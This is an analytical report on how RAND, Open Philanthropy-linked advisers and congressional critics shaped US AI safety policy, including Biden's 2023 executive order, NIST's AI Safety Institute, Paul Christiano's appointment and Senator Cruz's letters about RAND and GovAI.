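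RAND has described its part in several ways. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson said in 2023 that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND conducts research and then shares it "with policymakers". In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a spokesperson as saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had supplied expertise when policymakers asked for it. These statements can all be true if Alstott and his colleagues did the work and Matheny did not. But by 2025 President Trump had revoked the order and RAND was offering its help to the new administration, so it had a reason to play down its part.

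Other outlets made RAND's part sound larger. DailyAI wrote that it included "drafting the final documents", which goes well beyond supplying drafts that officials could rewrite. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, published in March 2024, originally stated that RAND had drafted the order. The article now carries an editor's note correcting that statement and says RAND helped "consult and guide" the order.

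The recording also captured an argument within RAND. Schreckinger (2023) reported in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, an interview with Bordelon for another Politico newsletter, that some employees worried RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy since taking Open Philanthropy's money. Schreckinger called this a "wave of internal concern" but did not say how many employees shared it. Their concern deserves some weight because they knew how RAND worked and had no obvious reason to embarrass it, but they may not have seen the drafts or known who had asked for them.

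The sharpest criticism came from an AI researcher whom Politico did not name. The researcher said RAND had been "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions" when it should have been helping the administration carry out its own priorities. This, the researcher said, had turned RAND from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation". Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, reprinted the remark. Hiday had already answered similar charges for RAND in October, when he said that its guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis or outcomes.

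### Where technical help ends

RAND, which manages four federally funded research centres, routinely helps officials write policy. Sella Nevo, who runs a small RAND centre on biological and emerging threats, told VentureBeat that Politico had adopted "a conspiratorial tone" about something RAND had done for decades. Bordelon didn't really dispute this. He told Schreckinger that it was not necessarily uncommon for people like Matheny and Alstott to go straight from the White House to a think tank that still advised it, but that their links to a movement with ties to the leading AI companies bothered him.

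The unnamed researcher's distinction is useful but hard to apply without knowing what the White House asked for. Suppose an official wants to know which AI models developers should report to the government. An adviser gives technical help by explaining why computing power is a rough guide to danger and what would follow from setting the threshold at 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations. An adviser who sends back a finished clause with a single threshold has made part of the decision, though the official can still refuse it. If nobody at the White House had been thinking about reporting requirements until the adviser suggested them, the suggestion is advocacy, however technical its language.

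RAND's 2025 statement describes work closer to the first case, while the researcher's accusation describes the last. The spokesperson's earlier phrase, "initial recommendations", could fit either, because officials sometimes ask outsiders both what a policy should be and how to word it.

Alstott's licensing plan of April 2023 was more clearly advocacy for a law. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the plan was meant to persuade Congress to require licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Alstott had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, labelled it as not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday explained the request for privacy by saying that the plan was not yet final, but this is less convincing because Alstott had already sent it to so many of the people who might act on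 it.

The label on the plan also weakens RAND's general defence. Alstott was honest to tell readers that the plan did not carry RAND's authority, but the label also suggests that the plan had not gone through the review RAND gives its research. His Senate testimony in September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), was in a similar position. Its footnotes describe the opinions as his alone and the testimony as "not a research publication", while listing the quality checks and funding disclosures that apply to publications. The two texts in which Alstott argued most directly for particular rules were thus both outside the system that RAND cites as proof of its independence.

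None of this makes the advocacy improper. A Senate subcommittee invited the testimony and published it. Matheny and Alstott had each worked for the White House science office and on the staff of the National Security Council, so officials there probably knew their views and could allow for them. The public could not do the same, because it learned of the drafts only from a leak.

### Alstott's recommendations and the text of the order

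Cruz's letter asserts that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The table sets them beside section 4.

| Alstott, September 2023 | Section 4, October 2023 | What section 4 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and check who is running very large jobs | Owners report clusters; Commerce proposes rules on foreign customers of cloud companies | A duty to secure clusters; checks on American customers |
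| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report what protections they have | Any minimum standard of security |
| Independent assessors examine these models before and during training and before release; unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report red-team results | Compulsory independent assessment; power to delay a release |
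| A "safe harbor" in which companies and government share safety problems | No counterpart; the nearest thing is an advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure | The safe harbour |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, check their customers | A screening framework covers customer checks; federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | A duty on every seller |
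| Sellers screen DNA above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for dangerous sequences | The same framework sets criteria for spotting dangerous sequences | A set length; a duty on every seller |

Cruz correctly identified the subjects of five recommendations but was wrong about the safe harbour. The order was weaker than Alstott had proposed on all five. Where he proposed requiring companies to do something, section 4 usually called for them to report whether they did it, or made it a condition of federal research funding.

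The biggest gap between Alstott's recommendations and the order is that the order left out independent assessment. Alstott compared such assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and it was his closest recommendation to a licence because it would have allowed a model to be held back. The White House may not have disagreed with him, since a president can demand information under an existing law much more easily than he can create a licensing system, which would probably have needed Congress. Section 4 also required the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help someone make weapons, so the administration had not ruled out going further.

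The best textual evidence for RAND's influence is the number 10²⁶, which appears in both Alstott's testimony and the order. But Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system yet made, so anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models would probably have chosen the same power of ten. The cluster thresholds differ. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the order's threshold meant tens of thousands of chips and perhaps 100,000, compared with Alstott's 10,000. The order's lower threshold for biological models has no counterpart in his testimony.

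His six points also don't cover large parts of section 4, including its provisions on labelling AI-generated images, on models whose weights anyone can download, and on a national security memorandum. Nothing in the testimony indicates that RAND staff drafted those passages too.

Others had proposed several of the shared ideas before Alstott testified. Section 4's rules for cloud companies built on President Trump's order of 19 January 2021, which had already called for identity checks on foreign customers. The DNA framework was to incorporate "existing United States Government guidance". Nevo pointed out to VentureBeat that the provisions on protecting model weights were already among AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House months before RAND published a report on the subject. He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it.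 His statement doesn't rule out involvement by others at RAND, because Matheny and Alstott co-wrote the same report.

The dates alone don't show who influenced whom. Alstott's April plan predates the companies' July commitments, so his ideas could have reached the White House before the companies promised anything. But if RAND was already helping with drafts in September, Alstott may have recommended some policies to the Senate because he knew the White House was planning them. Comparing the order with the April plan would reveal more than comparing it with the testimony, as Cruz did.

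### What came out later

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) added Freedom of Information Act records from an earlier period. While Matheny was at the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who led work on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, Matheny's former think tank at Georgetown. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the 1970 law on temporary assignments to federal agencies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

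The reimbursement makes this case different from a Horizon fellowship, because taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's time in government. The records show that Matheny recruited from an institution the foundation almost entirely funded, which is better evidence of a network than of the foundation buying influence.

The Examiner also noted that Buchanan had helped to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and that Anthropic supported such restrictions. For Anthropic's support, it cited a letter the company wrote in 2025, well after Buchanan joined the White House. A letter that late is poor evidence that Anthropic brought about the restrictions. The Examiner warned that ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions.

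Buchanan replied that he had followed the law and the ethics rules, and that he took orders only from Biden and senior White House officials. He said Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the same law to hire AI experts. His reply addressed who gave him orders, but critics of the network were more concerned with why people of one outlook kept getting the jobs. The hiring records offer little evidence on that question because they do not show whom else Matheny considered.

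Events in 2026 bear on whether a government needed RAND or its donors to become interested in such rules. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering oversight of advanced models, including a working group on how to evaluate them before release. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials because it could find and exploit security flaws, one of the dangers Biden's order used to define a dual-use model. In June Trump signed an executive order that shares certain tasks with Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's order expands voluntary oversight but does not require licensing.

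The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, returned to some of the order's ideas once a model could do what the order had warned about. This makes it harder to argue that only effective altruists, or people they paid, would want the government to examine powerful models. But RAND may have had some part in that return in 2026 too, since it had told Fox News that it was analysing AI evaluations and cybersecurity for the Trump administration's own plans. Even if the government would have adopted these ideas anyway, RAND may have helped it do so three years sooner.

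### Money, expertise and former colleagues

At least three things could have got Matheny and Alstott's advice into the order: their knowledge of the subject, their former colleagues in the White House, and the large new gift RAND had to spend on the subject. Critics emphasised the gift, but the dates are evidence against the simplest version of their claim, that Open Philanthropy paid RAND to adopt its views.

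In 2017, long before RAND received the money, Matheny worked at an intelligence research agency. He told an effective altruism forum that year that government jobs offered "low-hanging fruit" for members of the movement and that even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence. Fox News quoted the speech as evidence of a plan to fill the government with like-minded people. RAND's spokesperson said that Matheny simply wanted to encourage talented young people into public service. The speech shows that he already wanted effective altruists to gain influence in government, so the grant was not the source of that goal.

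Alstott had managed research on AI and biosecurity at the same agency before he joined the White House. By his own account, he had already circulated his detailed licensing plan in Congress by 19 April 2023, the month of the foundation's first large gift to RAND that year, so he must have done much of the work before that gift could have paid for any of it. The money may have mattered more later, by giving RAND the staff and time to help with the executive order over the summer and autumn.

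Bordelon told Schreckinger that the foundation's grants often came with few conditions beyond a subject to work on, and that the danger was that many think tanks would come to say the same thing. If so, Hiday could be entirely right that no funder altered RAND's conclusions, and the gifts could still have increased the amount of advice about catastrophic risk that reached the White House.

Matheny also had a tie to Anthropic unrelated to grants. In September 2023 he became one of five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses part of the company's board and would eventually choose most of it. RAND said that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". The order did not obviously favour Anthropic, since it would require the company to file reports like any other developer of large models. But a trustee who helps choose a company's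 board is not neutral about rules for that company, even if he owns no shares, and officials who used RAND's drafts should have known about his position.

Nobody has published the comparisons needed to separate these kinds of influence. If money was decisive, RAND's advice on AI should have changed after April 2023, or RAND researchers paid from other sources should have recommended something different. If ties to former colleagues mattered, people who left the same White House offices for institutes without Open Philanthropy money should have been about as successful at getting their wording into the order. Evidence of expertise would be clauses in the drafts that officials kept after checking them against advice from people they did not know.

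The most useful records would be the White House's requests to RAND, the dated drafts that RAND sent back, and accounts showing which budget paid for its staff's hours. In September 2024 Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in the order and to name everyone there who had worked on it.

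## The House Science Committee's letter on AI safety grants

Nine months before Cruz wrote to RAND, six members of the House Science Committee complained to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its plans to fund AI safety research. Politico reported that RAND was due to receive some of the money. NIST is a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a new AI Safety Institute led by NIST, as Khan (2023) told a House committee on the department's behalf. The institute was to support the department's work under Biden's executive order by testing advanced models and writing voluntary guidelines. It would also pay outside researchers, the plan the six members complained about.

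### The complaint and NIST's answer

The members wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on 14 December 2023. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, led the letter. The leaders of two subcommittees also signed: Republicans Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte, and Democrats Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee.

Their first complaint was that NIST planned research awards without public notice or competition. In Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Lucas's spokeswoman, Heather Vaughan, said NIST officials had told committee staff on 2 November that the agency meant to fund two outside groups. She said they did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or when they briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

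A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". This can be reconciled with Vaughan's account, because officials can intend to fund somebody before they formally decide to. But it does not show whether NIST had always planned a competition or thought of one after the committee objected. Vaughan worked for the letter's lead Republican, so she was not a neutral source, but she spoke on the record and gave dates that NIST did not dispute in its statement.

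An award without competition isn't necessarily improper. NIST was short of money, the executive order had given it tight deadlines, and a familiar partner could have started work sooner. But a public call would have let other researchers apply and made NIST justify its choice.

The members also criticised the research itself, writing that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work in response to expert criticism. They said researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. Foushee's office published these passages in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The members warned that good tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy could take years to develop, and that NIST should not rush. They asked it only for a staff briefing on how it would award and use the money.

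### How the letter became a story about RAND

The body of the letter does not mention RAND, Open Philanthropy or effective altruism. RAND appears only in a footnote, where the members cited its study of AI and biological attacks as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. Nextgov covered the letter in *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* without reporting that RAND or effective altruists had anything to do with it.

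Politico, by contrast, opened its story with a planned partnership between NIST and RAND. It relied on two unnamed sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a major technology company, to identify RAND as one of the two groups. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny this, and RAND did not answer questions about it. Both sources also said that RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy worried the committee's members and staff.

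They may have been right on both points. The committee had evidently looked at RAND's work, and letters signed by both parties tend to omit anything a signatory would object to. But the policy specialist was also a critic of RAND, who complained that it could take Open Philanthropy's money and still win government funds, and worked in an industry whose products the institute would be testing. The letter is good evidence that six members disliked the process and doubted the research, but not that they objected to the donor.

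Later writers left out the uncertainty. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* said the lack of transparency "centered around a potential grant to RAND". The Daily Beast wrote that links between effective altruism, RAND and the institute had drawn scrutiny from Democrats and Republicans. This coverage made the six members appear to be critics of effective altruism, though they had not named the movement.

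The committee's decision to take a Horizon fellow that year did not stop it from criticising AI safety research.

### Whether the scientific criticism was fair

Some of the members' criticisms applied to AI safety research in particular, and others to nearly any claim about AI. Data & Society, a research group that studies the social effects of technology, cited the letter for both kinds of criticism in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024). It wrote that safety methods and "claims about AI technologies themselves" were contested and lacked scientific validity, and therefore argued that civil-society groups and affected communities should help set the standards. The members had not proposed this in the passages they publicised.

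The RAND study is directly relevant to safety research because it concerned the kind of catastrophe that worries effective altruists. To find out whether a chatbot makes a biological attack easier, researchers need to compare people who use it with equally skilled people who have only the internet. They also need biologists to judge whether each group's plans would work. A mistake in either step could make a chatbot look more or less dangerous than it is, so the members had good reason to want outside experts to examine such a study before NIST relied on it.

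A lack of academic peer review is weaker evidence of poor quality. Think tanks often publish outside journals, and RAND has its own system of review. Journal publication may take so long that companies have replaced the model under study before the paper appears. One study also cannot show how a whole field behaves.

Other faults the members listed are common to AI research in general. Nextgov mentions invalid evaluation methods and research conducted behind corporate secrecy. A test of whether a model is racially biased can be as invalid as a test of whether it helps with weapons. If a company withholds the details of its model, outsiders will struggle to repeat its experiments on any subject. Biosecurity researchers have more reason than most to keep some details secret, since publishing everything could help an attacker, but their readers then have to take more on trust.

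The charge that the field is self-referential is the most damaging and the hardest to check. Testing it would require comparing how often safety researchers cite one another with how often researchers in other young fields do, and seeing whether safety researchers change their conclusions when outsiders object. But the disagreement over definitions was a reason to involve NIST, because much of a standards agency's work is settling definitions. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Politico that deciding what to measure can hide "ideological and political perspectives" in scientific language. If so, NIST could not settle the dispute over present and catastrophic harms by careful measurement alone.

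### The signatories and the institute's budget

Ten weeks after the letter, Stevens and Obernolte, joined by Lofgren, asked House appropriators for an additional $10 million to establish the institute, which suggests they were not trying to stop it. According to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), NIST would use the money to hire experts in testing models, support a joint research centre and run a consortium of outside organisations. The office's summary mentions no condition about competition or peer review.

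Senators Young, Heinrich and Rounds, who had all had Horizon fellows in their offices the previous autumn, led a companion request with Maria Cantwell. A critic could therefore suspect the fellows of helping the institute. But half of the members who had just criticised the research made the same request in the House, which suggests that support for the institute did not depend on who staffed an office.

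In March, Schumer announced up to $10 million for the institute. Locascio told the House committee in May that NIST was spending $6 million on it and would find it "very, very tough" to continue without more, as FedScoop reported in *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). For 2025, the administration wanted $50 million for NIST's work on AI, including $40.1 million for the institute, according to NIST's written answers to the committee (2024). Lucas had asked NIST to justify the amount, and officials began their reply by citing the billions that foreign governments and companies were investing in AI.

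Foushee was the most doubtful of the six about the institute's purpose. She had already dismissed talk of extinction as science fiction, and at the May hearing she complained of "ambiguities in the scope and direction" of the institute. She feared that it would concentrate on existential threats and neglect the "concrete tangible harms confronting us right now". Locascio promised that all the institute's work would be "science based". Foushee was asking which kind of harm the institute would put first, and this did not really answer her, because researchers can study either kind scientifically. Her written questions after the hearing were about NIST's decision to end funding for a forensic science centre.

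At the same hearing, Lucas praised NIST's work on AI but had a different worry, that new duties would draw a small agency away from its core programmes, as Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*.

In September 2024 the committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the institute into law under a new name, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The centre's standards would be voluntary. Stevens proposed lifting the bill's limit of $10 million a year, pointing out that Britain had put more than $100 million into its own institute and that America was competing with China. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the committee's leaders. Lucas called $10 million "more than enough" for now, according to the transcript Hendrix (2024) published in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. He said that NIST had spent $5 million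 on all its AI work that year, which is hard to reconcile with the $6 million figure Locascio had given for the institute alone.

Lofgren backed the bill but objected to the low funding and the new name. She told colleagues that the science behind AI safety was "in its infancy" and that researchers lacked good ways to measure the extra danger a model creates. She had signed much the same criticism in December, but now offered it as a reason to fund the work.

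The record is much more consistent with a demand for better research than with opposition to the institute. The signatories disagreed about how much to spend and, in Foushee's case, about which harms should come first. Baksh (2025) reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* that Obernolte was still trying to give the institute a basis in law in February 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order. MeriTalk reported that he announced another attempt after the Trump administration renamed the institute. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved an AI security bill 29–0. Foushee offered, then withdrew, an amendment to add assessments of AI's safety for children, which concerned the sort of present harm she had wanted the institute to consider.

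### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. At least two unnamed people with direct knowledge said that Raimondo had chosen him, and one of them alleged that officials had rushed the appointment through. Staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, and to the related view that humanity's long-term future should take priority, would damage the institute's objectivity.

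VentureBeat called this a revolt but did not say how many people had threatened to leave or whether its sources worked at NIST. The story is reasonable evidence that some staff were angry, but not that more than a handful were.

Christiano had strong technical credentials. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and started a project to test advanced models independently of their makers, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). This background makes it hard to argue that people worried about catastrophe only speculate.

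Coverage of his views was less careful. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that he had once predicted a 50 percent chance that AI development would end in doom, and The Daily Beast compared his estimate to a coin flip. Both summaries omitted that he gave those odds for a world that already had human-level AI, a condition included in a social media post that the Daily Beast article reproduced. Anyone who doubts that such systems will arrive would put the overall risk lower.

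Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the tasks in Biden's order, such as examining whether AI could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But he understood why NIST scientists were apprehensive about testing for "hypothetical risks". He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it would make NIST's best scientists leave.

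Raimondo went ahead on 16 April, naming Christiano head of AI safety and making four other senior appointments. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Locascio welcomed all five, saying they would help establish "measurement science". Christiano's job was to design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. Someone who believes AI is very dangerous can still run a fair test. Christiano's beliefs were more likely to affect which dangers he tested for first, and the job description had already settled much of that.

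### What became of the planned awards

In September 2024 NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre on testing and evaluating AI. According to the university, the money came from a standing grant programme. NIST had published the programme's call for applications, *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2024), on 4 March. The centre resembles the joint research centre in Stevens and Obernolte's budget request, and NIST had told Politico the previous December that it was considering "cooperative research opportunities". One of the two planned awards may therefore have become the Carnegie Mellon grant, made through a public call instead. But NIST could have made the same grant even if the committee had never written.

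It is unclear whether RAND ever received an award, or which group was the second one. The committee's letter and Politico's story would both have made a grant to RAND awkward, but NIST was also losing money. Its research budget fell by $33 million in 2024, and NIST told the committee that it proposed to take $12.3 million of that from grants and similar awards, mostly from funds it had not yet awarded. Officials tried to protect emerging technologies from the cuts, so an AI grant might have survived them. If NIST did drop RAND, NIST's internal records from that winter would be the best evidence of whether the criticism or the budget was responsible.

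## Senator Cruz's letters about RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas went further than the six House members, who had not mentioned effective altruism, by naming both the movement and Dustin Moskovitz. During 2024 he used press reports to question four federal agencies and then RAND, and in November he asked the Justice Department about a British research group. He was the ranking member (the senior minority-party senator) of the Senate Commerce Committee. He could ask questions and publish them but could not issue a subpoena alone, so nobody had to answer.

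### From Politico to the Senate

Cruz sent his first letters on 1 July 2024 to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. The White House had announced in April that agencies had met every 180-day deadline in Biden's executive order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that they were filling the gap with outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In his letter to Commerce, he asked for the name, duties and written agreement of everyone working there under the Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

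The question was fair because agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office. Cruz also had a stronger legal argument than Politico, since the Act covers federal agencies. But he left out Congress, where Politico had found Horizon fellows working for both Republicans and Democrats, and a former fellow on the staff of his own committee.

Within a few paragraphs, the letter moved from a suspicion about a foundation to a claim about AI companies. Cruz cited Politico's October 2023 investigation for the "reasonable concerns" of critics that fellows were shaping policy to suit their funders. He cited a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and two departments. From this, and from reports that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had also funded White House staff, he concluded that large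 AI companies were influencing the administration "from the inside". The headline of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*, also attributed the funding to companies, though Cruz offered no example of an AI company paying anyone's salary.

### The censorship charge against RAND

On 13 September Cruz wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. He argued that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked, that it now wanted similar control over AI while the technology was young, and that RAND had helped with both.

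Cruz described the social media effort as a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", a phrase he took from a dissent in the Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority had ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so the court did not decide whether officials had censored anyone.

Cruz relied on statements by Vice President Kamala Harris to connect social media to AI. She had defined AI risks to include "threats to humanity as a whole, as well as threats to individuals", and had called disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy. If safety includes protection from disinformation, a safety rule might become a rule about speech. But section 4 of the executive order, which Cruz described as a plan to control speech, identified dangerous models by their usefulness for weapons, hacking and escaping human control. Its provision most closely related to speech dealt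 with labelling AI-generated images.

In a later letter, Cruz used a better example, the guidance NIST published in July 2024 under Biden's executive order on AI. It listed misinformation and hate speech among the things AI developers should try to reduce. The guidance was voluntary, but a developer that wanted the government's goodwill might follow it anyway, and a conservative could reasonably ask who would decide what counted as misinformation.

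His evidence about RAND itself consisted of two contracts and two publications:

- In September 2021 the Department of Homeland Security hired RAND to study which of its missions false information could harm.
- In June 2022 the department gave RAND a contract, without competition, to plan research on countering such information.
- A RAND paper of May 2023 discussed tracking false information in the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds. Cruz called this spying.
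- A RAND paper of April 2024 suggested that the government consider "requirements for basic content moderation regimes" for AI, or make developers liable for what their systems produce.

The contracts show that RAND studied misinformation for the government, but not that it had anyone's posts removed. Cruz himself notes in a footnote that the administration froze millions of dollars for such research in the summer of 2022. The April 2024 paper is the strongest item, because rules on what a chatbot may write do affect speech. But it appeared almost six months after Biden signed the order, so it is poor evidence of what RAND wanted the order to do.

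The two parts of the accusation also concern different work by different people. Cruz used Politico's reporting on drafts of the order and Senate testimony by the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott as evidence of RAND's influence on the order. None of Alstott's six recommendations was about speech.

In 2023, Deborah Raji and other critics told Politico that the funded network was distracting Congress from present harms, including misinformation. Cruz used the reporting on who had influenced the order, but he accused RAND of worrying too much about misinformation.

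### What Cruz wrote about RAND's backers

Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This was inaccurate, because a company's charitable arm gives away the company's money, and Open Philanthropy's came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, as Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* also reported. Lazzaro, summarising Politico's report in October 2023, had called the foundation "backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and tied to leading AI firms", which was still accurate. Cruz could have described Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, a real conflict of interest, without presenting the foundation as part of the company.

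Cruz said the foundation gave RAND $16 million in 2023, which understates the total because it leaves out the biosecurity grant. He also said the whole sum was for work on the risks of advanced AI, although part of it paid for RAND's new China centre.

Cruz told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of the trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board. He cited Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page from September 2023. The page said trustees serve one-year terms, so its list of members needed checking a year later. Matheny had left in December 2023. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that he stepped down to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work.

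The error matters less than it might seem, because Matheny did belong to the trust in the weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz would have been right about the period he was investigating if he had written "you were". Anthropic's explanation would then have helped him, because the company conceded in it that the two roles might conflict.

Cruz's example of a tie to OpenAI was weaker. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, had left OpenAI's board in November 2023 after she and other directors tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. After that dispute, she was unlikely to be promoting the company's commercial interests.

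Cruz also wrote that Matheny, RAND's chief executive, sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, citing Horizon's website. Open Philanthropy funded both organizations, and Horizon placed fellows at RAND. This connection deserved more attention than it got. It is a closer institutional link than a trust seat Matheny had given up nine months earlier, though it isn't evidence that anyone gave improper advice.

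### What Cruz asked RAND to hand over

Cruz gave RAND two weeks, until 27 September, to respond, and invited anyone who knew about the matter to contact his office. He wanted a detailed account of RAND's part in the order and the names of everyone there who had worked on it or advised the government about it before publication. He also asked which staff had joined from the federal government since the order was signed, and which had been paid by another organisation since Biden took office. Finally, he asked about all federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation.

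The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024) lists two more demands, one about all meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023 and one for all documents and research RAND had given the government since January 2021. Benton's summary shortens some of the requests, so it may omit limits that Cruz set.

The meetings and the names would have largely settled how much RAND contributed to the order and whether officials had asked for its help. The demand for all documents, as Benton describes it, was far too broad, because most of what RAND gives the military and other agencies has nothing to do with AI or speech.

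Neither RAND nor Cruz appears to have published a reply from RAND. RAND may have answered privately, or it may have ignored Cruz, who could not compel a response.

### What the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires

Ten weeks later, on 21 November, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit then based in Oxford. In this letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that GovAI had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA).

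Congress passed FARA in 1938 to expose people who were spreading Nazi propaganda. The Act doesn't ban lobbying for foreigners. It makes those who do it register with the Justice Department and disclose whom they work for, what they do and what they are paid. Wilful failure to register is a crime. Put simply, the duty arises when four conditions hold:

1. There is a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or an organisation based abroad.
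2. Somebody acts as its agent, or at its order or request, or under its direction or control.
3. That person carries out political activities for it in the United States, or does certain other work, such as representing it before federal officials.
4. No exemption applies.

Cruz's paraphrase made the second condition easier to meet. He wrote that an organisation must register if a foreign principal has "directed, controlled, financed, or subsidized" its activities and it engages in political activities for that principal. In the Act, those words describe an intermediary who passes on the principal's wishes. Someone must still act at the intermediary's order or request, so foreign money alone does not make its recipient an agent.

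### Testing the case against GovAI

Cruz listed GovAI's comments on federal requests for information, its appearance at a Senate forum on AI, and its staff's lobbying in Washington. He also listed its membership of a NIST consortium, NIST's citations of its work in draft guidance, and a conference in San Francisco that it was co-hosting that week with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

Most of this came from GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), which says that GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, and his colleague Markus Anderljung "met with policymakers" in Washington. Cruz wrote that GovAI staff had "personally lobbied" them. The economist Anton Korinek made the Senate appearance, speaking about AI and jobs at one of Chuck Schumer's forums.

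FARA defines political activities broadly, as any activity intended to influence American policy "in any way". Meetings with policymakers and comments to an agency could well qualify, but a citation by NIST does not, because NIST made it.

It is harder to say whom GovAI acted for. Cruz wrote that it "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'" and concluded that it should register. But FARA requires the agent to register, not the principal. There are two ways to fix his argument.

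GovAI could itself be the foreign principal, with its American branch or its travelling staff as the agents. Cruz called that branch "merely a shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) instead describes the American charity as the parent, with full control of the British company. Cruz wrote before that report came out, but he took his evidence about the directors' citizenship from a British company register, which would list the British company's board, not the American charity's.

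This does not refute the argument, because an organisation whose main place of business is abroad can be a foreign principal wherever it is incorporated. GovAI's leaders and most of its activity were in Britain. On a literal reading of the Act, an employee who flew from Oxford to Washington to argue for a policy on GovAI's behalf might count as its agent. That is the best version of Cruz's case, but he did not make it clearly, and it would apply to almost any foreign think tank whose staff visit Congress.

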